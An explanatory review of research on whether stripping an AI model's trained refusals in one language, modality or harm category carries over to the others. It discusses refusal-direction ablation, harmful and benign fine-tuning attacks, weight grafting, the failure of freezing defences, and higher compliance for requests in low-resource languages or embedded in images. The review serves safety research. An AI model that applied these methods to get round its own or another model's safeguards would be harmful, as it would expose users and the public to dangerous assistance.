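# Whether removing an AI model's safeguards in one language, modality or harm category removes them in the others

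## How a multimodal model comes to refuse, and how transfer is measured

Developers train AI language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help forging a passport or poisoning someone. These trained refusals are the model's safeguards. They differ from guard models, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

Many current models accept more than one kind of input, or modality. Vision-language models accept images as well as text, audio language models accept speech, and omni-modal models accept several such modalities. Most of these models also work in dozens of languages, but their safety training is mostly in written English. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further, which may weaken its refusals, on purpose or by accident. If training on English text weakens them, the model might also stop refusing spoken requests, requests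 in Swahili, or requests about another kind of harm. Researchers call it transfer when a change made with one language, modality or kind of harm shows up in another.

### From request to refusal

Suppose someone types a request for help with forging a passport. The model splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The vectors pass through a series of layers, of which Qwen2.5-Omni, an omni-modal model from Alibaba, has 28. Each layer computes new vectors, called activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to produce its answer one token at a time. Refusals tend to start the same way. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) collected 300 refusals from Qwen2.5-Omni, all of which began with "I'm".

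Now suppose the person says it aloud. A separate network for sound, called an encoder, turns the recording into vectors, and a projector maps these into the space of vectors that the language model takes as input. They then go through the same layers as typed words. *OmniSIFT* (2026) describes encoders, projectors and a language-model backbone as the typical omni-modal design, and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) gives the same three parts for images and video.

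Audio models differ in how much of the sound reaches the backbone. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) compares three of them. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output through a small two-layer network, Qwen2.5-Omni passes it on almost unchanged, and Kimi-Audio runs two encoders side by side. DeSTA2.5, which Foo and Lee tested, also gives the backbone a written transcript, so a spoken request reaches it partly as text.

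A picture can carry the request as written words, which the model has to read. It can also show the passport, next to a typed question that looks harmless without the picture.

Whatever the route, the refusal comes mostly from the backbone. D'Incà and colleagues explain that developers train the backbone to refuse, and the multimodal model inherits this behavior. It gets little safety training of its own because unsafe images and recordings are harder to collect than unsafe text. The inherited refusal usually works, but not always. Before any further training, the three audio models that Roh and colleagues tested complied with between 0.2% and 7.7% of the spoken requests from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful prompts.

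This text is mostly English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, finds that training methods also favor English, and concludes that what models learn from English safety training does not reliably carry over to other languages.

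Not every model is built by adding encoders to a finished backbone. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that was first trained on text, image and audio tokens together and given encoders afterwards. Even when a model is built by adding encoders, later training may change the backbone. *OmniVinci* (2025) describes training the audio encoder and projector first, with the language model frozen, then training all three together. After the second stage, the model had become worse at understanding images. This loss of ability was unrelated to safety, but it shows that training in one modality can disturb another through their shared backbone.

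### How fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and companies routinely use it to adapt models to their own work. Harmful data weaken refusal, but harmless data can too. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open models on 100 everyday instructions with ordinary answers. The harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Llama also lost nearly 14 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the damage to that model went beyond refusal. With LoRA, a lighter method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, Llama's harmful-compliance rate fell to 2.4% after training on 100 examples but reached 44.8% with 5,000.

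Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations based on the model. Safety training may shape only the first few tokens of an answer, it may affect only a sparse set of weights, or it may weaken as the model reverts towards its original training. Other explanations are based on the data, where a few examples may happen to work against safety training. Guo and colleagues tested that idea by fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose effect on the weights was least like that of openly harmful data. Llama's compliance still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% when the examples were chosen at random. This suggests that such examples make the loss of safety worse, but that much of it happens without them.

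They argue that the model still computes a leaning towards refusal after fine-tuning, but that a stronger leaning towards compliance overtakes it in the last layers. Two findings support this. When they measured the leaning at each layer, the refusal signal rose much as it had before fine-tuning. Ten safety examples were also enough to bring compliance back to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had lost what it had learned about harm. They also found that copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the margin for refusal. This is weaker evidence, because a model computes its next token directly from those activations, so the copy was almost certain to work. All of these results come from English text, in models of seven or eight billion parameters.

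### Recognising harm and refusing it

To refuse a request, a model has to represent it as harmful (recognition) and then act on that by declining. When a model complies with a harmful request, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. The answer alone rarely shows which happened.

Measurements inside models suggest that recognising harm and refusing are distinct steps. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the direction in the activations that marks harmfulness and the one that refusal depends on have a cosine similarity of only 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Foo and Lee found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-Omni. A simple classifier at layer 8 separates harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly, yet erasing the difference at that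 layer hardly changes the model's leaning towards refusal. Erasing it at layer 16 changes that leaning about seventy times as much. Only their harmless requests followed templates, so the classifier may partly be detecting phrasing.

Roh and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning makes audio models less likely to refuse harmful requests but leaves their ability to recognize them intact. Their evidence is partly indirect. The audio encoder stayed fixed during training, and adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests after training reduced compliance with AdvBench requests to almost zero. The fixed encoder ensures that the same vectors enter the backbone, but it doesn't show that recognition stayed intact there, because training changed the backbone's weights. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they also had only one compliant answer from which to estimate the model's activations when it does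 not refuse.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, gave four open vision-language models the same unsafe requests as text alone and as text with an image. All four refused the image version less often. When the models failed to refuse, between 83% and 98% of their answers engaged with the harmful intent, and the paper counts these as cases of recognised intent. An answer that stays on topic shows that the model picked up what the user wanted, but doesn't show whether it also represented the request as harmful.

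### One mechanism or several

The simplest hypothesis is that one mechanism handles refusal for every language, modality and kind of harm. If so, removing refusal in one area should remove it in the others. For example, a model that no longer refuses in English should also comply with harmful requests in Bengali or in speech. The rival hypothesis is that models have separate mechanisms, in which case removing refusal in one area should leave it intact in the others.

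There is some evidence for both views. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on harmful prompts in ten languages. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. The strongest statistical factor behind this pattern was more than seven times as strong as the next, though only about three times as strong in a second dataset. They interpret this as a sign of a shared mechanism inside the models. That conclusion seems premature, because the factor describes differences between models, and a developer who trained eighteen separate refusals with equal care would produce the same pattern. In support of the other view, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in languages with little training text connect only weakly to the activation patterns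 behind English safety, but this evidence is also only correlational.

Models may well recognize harmful requests differently in each language and modality but share a single refusal step. Disabling that step would then stop refusals everywhere, while damaging only the recognition of harmful speech would leave the model still refusing typed requests. *MMAligner* found that text training had left a boundary in the activations beyond which the models refuse. When the researchers pushed even harmless image inputs across it, the models refused those too, but unsafe image inputs mostly fell short of it. This suggests that the refusal step works for images but that images seldom trigger it. Consistent with this, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that refusal across ten models depended mainly on the typed query and much less on the picture.

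A model that refuses in English but complies in Tajik may have a single refusal mechanism that Tajik requests don't trigger, so uneven safeguards in an unmodified model do not show that it has separate mechanisms. If removing safeguards in one language, modality or harm category removes them in all the others, that doesn't quite prove a shared mechanism either, because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the backbone and could disable two mechanisms at once.

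### Reading a transfer table

A table is a convenient way to report transfer. Each row is a language, modality or harm category in which the researchers removed refusal, and each column is one in which they then tested the model. Each cell gives the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests. Cells where the row and column match show whether the removal worked. High rates throughout the table suggest a shared refusal mechanism, while high rates only in the matching cells suggest separate ones.

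*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) provides such a table for the model Qwen2.5-14B. The intervention removed a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had found that a direction of this kind governs refusal. Each row of the table takes the direction from a different language.

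| Source of the removed direction | Tested in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Going by the Tajik column alone, every removal looks devastating, with rates from 85% to 99%. But the unmodified model already complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik. This is a ceiling effect: removal appears to do little, or the final rate appears to prove much, because the model was complying all along. Ivanova corrects for it with a normalised effect:

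(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The effect of removing safeguards is the rise in the percentage of harmful requests the model answers, divided by the largest rise possible. For example, a hypothetical model answers 10% of harmful requests in one language before the removal and 91% after it. The rate rises 81 of a possible 90 points, so the effect is 0.9. In another language, the rate goes from 90% to 91%, which is 1 of a possible 10 points, so the effect is only 0.1 even though both languages end at 91%.

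In Ivanova's results, removing the English direction raises compliance in Tajik by only seven points, but that is 0.89 of the possible increase. Removing the Tajik direction doesn't raise compliance in Tajik at all, but it raises compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 0.63 of the possible increase. The Belarusian result seems at odds with Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't work reliably on any target.

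The normalised effect is unstable when compliance has little room to rise. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir by 15.7 points, and because compliance could have risen by only 12.1 points, the normalised effect is −1.30. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in Bashkir by 1.6 points, a normalised effect of 0.13. The 95% confidence interval for the resulting compliance rate, 86.9% to 92.1%, includes the starting rate, so this removal may have had no effect.

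The rates also depend on the judge, usually another language model, that classifies answers as compliant or not. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise of government AI safety institutes, compared a judge with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often when they disagreed, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then shared harmful content, an error that makes a model look safer than it is.

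Compliance rates also depend on how garbled answers are counted. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), a judge sorted 311 Swahili answers from Llama-3-8B into 129 unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid. It found no invalid answers in English. The Swahili compliance rate is 41% with the invalid answers included and 59% without them. Ivanova counts everything except a refusal as compliance, so a garbled answer in Tajik would raise the rate, whereas it would lower the rate if the judge counted only harmful answers as compliance.

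Translation can also affect the results, since many of the test requests in other languages were first written in English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) points out that translation models may refuse to translate a harmful-looking request or alter its meaning. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or disappear. Even a faithful translation may not test what the original was meant to test. The Canadian team in the joint exercise judged Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright since 2016, so a prompt meant to test copyright violation no longer did so.

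Translation errors may cause little distortion overall. In the study of 61 configurations, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder or easier particular prompts became to refuse outside English, though gross mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases. However, the ten languages in that study's main dataset did not include Bashkir or Tajik. Ivanova, who lacks native proficiency in either language, checked the machine translations into both using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

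## Tests of unmodified models: how evenly safeguards cover languages and modalities

Because of the ceiling effect, removal experiments are informative only where the model refused requests before modification. Unmodified models' refusal rates vary widely between languages and modalities.

### Languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages and gave them to three open models. They translated the answers back into English and used a classifier, WildGuard, to decide whether the model had complied. The table gives the compliance rates.

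| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
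| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

In all three models, the compliance rate in Yoruba was far from the rates in the other languages. Among those other languages, the amount of training text explains only part of the variation. Wang and colleagues count Polish and Thai among the languages with less text, yet Llama complied less often in both than in Chinese, which has plenty. Qwen complied slightly less often in Spanish than in English.

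Compliance with English requests could rise by at least 90 points in each of these three models. With Yoruba requests, it could rise by only 17 points in Llama and 26 in Qwen, compared with 43 in Gemma. Only Gemma therefore leaves much room to test whether removing safeguards in English also removes them in Yoruba. Gemma's compliance with Yoruba requests did rise when Wang and colleagues removed a refusal direction taken from English.

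In another set of tests, the languages with the least training text looked the safest. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) gave three vision-language models harmful text requests in up to 12 languages, each with a plain black image. Two of the models, PALO and Parrot, had learned most of their languages late in training, from translated instructions. They gave unsafe answers to between 24% and 33% of requests in languages such as English, Spanish, French and Chinese. In Bengali and Urdu, PALO's rates were 6% and 4%.

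PALO rarely refused in Bengali or Urdu either. It described pictures that weren't there, repeated filler text or went off topic, and the judge marked these answers as safe. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". The third model, Qwen3-VL, had multilingual data at every stage of its training and showed the opposite pattern, giving unsafe answers 3% of the time in English, 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali. A weakness in a model's Bengali safeguards can show up only if the model understands Bengali reasonably well.

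The two studies also score garbled answers differently. WildGuard may count them as compliance, which would make Yoruba look less protected than it is. The second study's judge counts them as safe, which makes Urdu look better protected than it is. Reporting refusals and harmful answers separately avoids this problem, because garbled answers then count as neither.

### Modalities

Comparisons between modalities have the same problem, since a model may fail to read an image. *Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) moved the key words of typed requests into an image and tested four older open models. On harmless control questions, the models understood nearly everything as text and much less once the words were in the image. They also refused fewer harmful requests, even among those they had understood. The drop in refusals was largest for medical requests, which they had mostly refused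 as text. For cyberattacks and hate speech, the models had seldom refused the typed version, so refusals had little room to fall, which is another case of the ceiling effect.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that checks comprehension separately. It presents each of 972 harmful requests in 24 versions, for a total of 23,328 test items. Four versions use a single modality: text, image, video or audio. Eight pair text with one other modality, and twelve combine text, sound and either an image or a video. The pictures may show the harmful content, spell it out in words, or do both, and the speech comes with or without background noise. Because all 24 versions carry the same request, differences in results between them should reflect the modality and not the subject.

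For every item, the researchers also asked the model a harmless question about what it perceived. They kept only the items that it had understood and worked out two rates from these: C, the share that drew a harmful answer, and R, the share that the model refused. They combined these into a safety score:

safety score = (1 − C) × (1 + 0.5 × R) / 1.5

A model that refuses everything scores 1. One that never gives a harmful answer but never refuses either, perhaps because it changes the subject, scores 0.67. The consistency score then measures how much the 24 safety scores differ from one another, where σ is their standard deviation:

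consistency = e^(−5σ)

Consistency is 1 when the scores are identical and 0.6 when their standard deviation is about 0.1. Of the eleven models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni scored above 0.6 on both safety and consistency.

| Model | Safety, one modality | Text plus one other | Text, sound and vision | Average safety | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
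| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
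| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

Every model did worse as requests combined more modalities. MiniCPM-o gave harmful answers to 18% of the single-modality requests it understood and to 60% of those that combined text, sound and vision. The combined requests present the harmful content more than once, in sound as well as in the picture. This repetition should help if recognising harm only requires noticing it somewhere in the input.

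An unsafe model can have a high consistency score. Unified-IO 2 has the highest because it is about equally unsafe in every modality, so there is little refusal to remove in any of them. VITA-1.5 has much more refusal to remove, but mainly for requests in a single modality.

Some of the printed scores do not match the printed rates. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 27.5% of the requests that combined text, sound and vision, and refused 63.5%. The formula gives a score of about 0.64 for these rates, but the printed score is 0.75, and the difference is too large to come from rounding or averaging. If the scores were recomputed from the rates, the model's average safety would still be above 0.6. Its consistency would probably also stay above 0.6, but would fall from 0.79 to a little under 0.7.

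The closed models that Pan and colleagues tested all come from Google, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also shows a gap between text and images. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a visual encoding of harmful requests succeeded 40.9% of the time on this model, compared with 10.7% for its textual equivalent.

### Languages and modalities together

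A model might refuse harmful requests typed in Arabic or shown in an image in English, but comply when the request is shown in an image in Arabic. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests such combinations with 100,440 pairs of images and text in ten languages. About half the pairs combine harmful text with a harmless image, while in the rest the harm lies mainly in the image. The researchers tested eleven open models from seven families and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 93% of a sample of 3,840 answers.

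Average compliance differed little between languages, ranging from 37.5% in English to 44.0% in Finnish. But the benchmark includes no language as poorly covered as Yoruba. It treats only English and Chinese as high-resource and groups French, German, Japanese and Spanish with Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian.

The differences are clearer when the two halves are kept apart:

| Where the harm lies | English and Chinese | The other eight languages |
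|---|---|---|
| Mainly in the text | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Mainly in the image | 34.4% | 31.7% |

Given harmful text, the models complied more often in languages other than English and Chinese, as one would expect if safety training is mostly in those two. Given harmful images, they complied less often in the other languages. Each pattern held in six of the seven model families, with Gemma-3 the exception for text and Qwen3-VL the exception for images.

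The text and image halves contain different requests, so the figures do not show that harmful images are safer than harmful text. The researchers could make a direct comparison within the image half. Compliance was 21% when the image only depicted the harmful content, 35% when it spelled the content out in writing, and 40% when it did both. Models seem to comply more readily when a harmful image contains words.

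If so, lettering in a script that a model reads badly should produce less compliance. Malik and colleagues found this in PALO and Parrot. With English lettering, the two models gave unsafe answers to up to 35% and 39% of requests. With Bengali, Hindi or Urdu lettering, PALO's rate fell to between 0% and 4%, even though it almost never refused.

Qwen3-VL showed no such collapse, which is consistent with Lingua-SafetyBench, where it was the exception. Malik and colleagues conclude that it reads the harmful lettering in many scripts and actively refuses, but their results only partly support this. Depending on the language, Qwen3-VL refused 4% to 21% of these requests and gave unsafe answers to 5% to 16%, so at least 63% of its answers in each language were neither refusals nor unsafe. Some of these may be sensible, harmless replies, but the rates alone don't rule out that the model often misunderstood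 the request.

The languages in which safeguards are weak also vary by model. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested three unmodified models on part of the same benchmark. With harmful text, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision complied with 5% of requests in English and 27% in Japanese, while Gemma-3-4B complied with 30% in English and 16% in Japanese. With harmful images, Llama again complied more often in Japanese and Gemma more often in English. A good language for testing transfer in one model may therefore be a poor choice in another.

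Newer models refuse more harmful requests, but less evenly across languages. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL, average compliance in Lingua-SafetyBench fell from 54% to 47% to 31%. For harmful text, however, the compliance gap between English and Chinese, taken together, and the other eight languages widened from 2.5 to 7.0 to 11.9 points. Compliance fell in both groups, but it fell further in English and Chinese. Experiments that remove safeguards from recent models therefore start with more refusal in every language, but also with a larger imbalance between languages.

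### Developers' own figures

Results that developers publish about their own models are harder to use here. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists text, multilingual and image results separately, but as changes from Gemini 3 Pro of 0.10 points on text, 0.11 across languages and 0.33 on images. Any gap between text and images is therefore nearly the same in both models, but the changes can't be used to determine whether that gap is large or exists at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also no longer Google's latest model, as Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026.

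Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different levels of protection, summarises refusal across all harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its website, claude.ai. Testing the model on claude.ai would therefore overstate how much refusal the weights alone provide, and fine-tuning changes the weights.

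### Failed recognition or missing refusal

Uneven compliance rates show that safety training has not spread evenly, but they do not show whether models fail to recognize harmful requests or recognize them and fail to refuse. Shi, Shao and colleagues suggest one explanation of each kind. Models may comply more with harmful images in English and Chinese because they read images better in those languages, and more with harmful text in other languages because safety training covers those languages less. This is plausible, but their direct evidence is a few example answers. Compliance with harmful text would rise just as much if the models understood the words but did not recognize the harm in them.

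Pan and colleagues checked comprehension, which rules out cases where the model could not make out the input at all. The check is not conclusive, because a model can describe a picture correctly without representing the accompanying request as harmful.

*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition more directly by asking omni-modal models to judge whether a situation was safe, given an image, a sound and a spoken remark written out as text. The benchmark has 1,196 situations in pairs that differ only in a detail or two. The best models were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the image with a written description, accuracy rose clearly in the three models they tried this on. This suggests that models miss danger in images that they would recognize in text. But the researchers had generated the images from these same descriptions,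 which named the important details outright, and that may explain part of the improvement. The test also did not measure whether a model that recognizes the danger would refuse.

Refusals of harmless requests also help explain why safeguards are weaker in some languages. A model that is less inclined to refuse in a language should refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often, while one that is worse at telling the two apart should wrongly comply and wrongly refuse more often. In Lingua-SafetyBench, when the harm was in the text, six of the seven model families made both errors more often outside English and Chinese, which suggests that they were worse at recognizing harm. The seventh, Gemma-3, refused both kinds of request more often in the other languages, including 5.3% of harmless requests against 2.0% in English and Chinese, as though its threshold for refusing were lower there.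 The evidence from the other six is weak, because wrongful refusals rose by less than one percentage point for most of them. It does agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that activations in their text models often separated harmful from harmless requests poorly in languages other than English.

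## Fine-tuning in one language and testing in others

The most direct test of transfer between languages is to fine-tune a model on data in one language and measure its refusals in others. Two large experiments of this kind seem to give conflicting results. In the first, harmful training data in a single language weakened refusal in every language tested. In the second, harmless data weakened refusal in some models and languages and strengthened it in others.

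### Harmful training data

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They prepared the dataset in nine languages (English, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Tagalog), fine-tuned each model on a single language, and tested it in all nine. They counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models both classified it as harmful.

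Compliance rose in all the languages, whichever one they had trained on. These are the rates for Qwen-2 after training on English, with the normalised effect (the rise divided by the largest rise possible):

| Tested in | Before | After | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 0.51 |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.49 |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 0.47 |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 0.40 |
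| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 0.34 |

There is no ceiling effect here because the model complied so rarely before fine-tuning. Training in English raised compliance nearly as much in Chinese and Italian as in English, and about two-thirds as much in Bengali. The increase varied less across languages for Llama-3.1, whose compliance went from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic and from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali. However, none of the nine languages is as poorly covered as Yoruba, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in languages where models refuse little to begin with.

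Poppi and colleagues say that the models kept their abilities in all these languages, based on a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test. This is roughly true of Llama-3.1, but Qwen-2's score in Bengali fell from 50.5% to about 42%, whether the training data were in English, Italian or Chinese. Since guessing scores 25%, Qwen-2 lost about a third of its margin above chance. That may be one reason why its compliance rose least in Bengali, because two judges are less likely to agree that a muddled answer is harmful.

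Poppi and colleagues argue that the safeguards fail across languages because the models store safety in a form that doesn't depend on language. The compliance rates alone can't establish this, because a readiness to answer harmful requests might spread between languages even if each language had its own refusal mechanism. The researchers therefore looked at which weights the training had changed.

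### Finding the weights responsible

Fine-tuning changes a great many weights, most of which have little to do with refusal. To find the ones that matter, Poppi and colleagues gave each weight an importance score, averaged over a set of harmful requests with compliant answers:

importance = |(weight after − weight before) × gradient of the loss|

The loss is higher when the original model assigns the harmful answer a lower probability, and the gradient is how steeply the loss changes as a weight changes. Multiplying the gradient by the weight's change estimates how much the loss would change if only that weight moved to its new value. For example, a weight that moved by 0.02 where the gradient is 3 scores 0.06, while a weight that moved five times as far where the gradient is 0.1 scores only 0.01.

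A high score doesn't show that the change weakened refusal, because taking the absolute value discards the sign. So the researchers tested the scores by copying the 20% of weights with the highest scores from the fine-tuned model into the original. The resulting model complied with harmful English requests about as often as the fine-tuned one. When they selected weights only by how much fine-tuning had changed them, they had to copy more to get the same effect. When they selected weights using harmless data, the model stayed safe. This second control is more important because it shows that copying a large set of altered weights is not enough by itself to make the model comply.

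The score can also be calculated separately for each language. A model fine-tuned on English has one set of weight changes, but the gradient can come from harmful examples in Italian or Arabic, which gives each language its own top 20%. Poppi and colleagues measured how far these sets overlap. Two random sets would share 20% of their members. As a stricter baseline, they used the overlap with the set selected using harmless examples in the training language.

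| Model | Trained on | Overlap with each other language | Shared by all five languages | Overlap with harmless baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | English | 61.5–90.5% | 45.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-2 | Italian | 54.3–83.4% | 44.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen-2 | Chinese | 50.4–84.6% | 40.7% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | English | 98.9% | 97.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | French | 67.2–69.3% | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | Hindi | 66.7–71.2% | 57.0% | 50.8% |

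The weights for every pair of languages overlap more than the harmless baseline. The overlap across all five languages also exceeds that baseline, even though five sets normally share fewer members than two. But the harmful examples in different languages are translations of one another, while the harmless examples are about entirely different things, so some of the extra overlap may come from shared subject matter rather than safety. Comparing translations of the same harmless examples would show how much.

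Overlap is also a poor predictor of how much training weakens refusal. In Qwen-2 trained on English, the Italian set overlaps with the English one far more than the Chinese set does (90.5% against 71.4%), but refusal weakened about equally in Italian and Chinese. And Qwen-2 trained on Chinese complied more often in English than in Chinese. Poppi and colleagues suggest that this second result may arise because the judges are more sensitive in some languages than in others.

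Grafting gives stronger evidence than overlap. When the researchers copied only the weights shared by all five languages from the English-trained Qwen-2, compliance rose to 31.7% in English and to between 20.0% and 29.8% in the other four. They also grafted Llama-3.1's shared weights onto a version that other developers had adapted to Turkish. Compliance in Turkish rose from 2.9% to 19.4%, although the researchers had not used Turkish to choose the weights. Full fine-tuning has larger effects, so the shared weights account for only part of the damage.

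### Why freezing those weights fails

Earlier research found that freezing the limited set of weights that refusal seems to depend on does not protect it during fine-tuning. The researchers guessed that training uses alternative pathways, meaning other weights that can undo refusal just as well. Poppi and colleagues tested this by freezing the shared weights, repeating the harmful training and then locating the important weights again.

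The new set necessarily shared no weights with the old one, because a frozen weight doesn't change and so always scores zero. But the new set worked about as well as the old one, which freezing did not guarantee. Grafted onto the original Qwen-2, it raised compliance to 30.5% in English and to between 16.2% and 30.8% in the other languages.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found the same thing with whole layers in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They copied activations from the intact model into the damaged one, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusal came back. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the harmful training, which still cut the models' refusal of harmful requests from more than 90% to 3% or less. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which refusal could be recovered moved from layer 15 to layer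 27 or 28.

Freezing helped somewhat. For example, a judge rated 23% to 63% of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe with freezing, compared with about 90% without it. Freezing also preserved most of Llama's refusals when the training data contained only ten harmful examples, but not when it contained 25. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect against a few harmful examples that get into a dataset by accident, but not against someone who chooses the data.

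Their tests were in English only. In Poppi and colleagues' experiment, both the old and the new weights affected all five languages. This would be expected if the languages share a refusal step that many different weights feed into, but also if training simply taught the model to comply, using whatever weights were available.

### Harmless training data

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data rather than on examples of complying with harmful requests. They generated 1,000 everyday questions with answers, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and translated them from English into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to fine-tune six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families. They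 ran each setup three times at each of two training lengths. Including the original models and some further variants, the study covered 357 models.

Each model received 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in the language of its training data. Native speakers had checked every translated request and rewritten the inaccurate ones. The study can therefore show whether training in Hindi affects refusal in English, but not whether it affects refusal in Danish.

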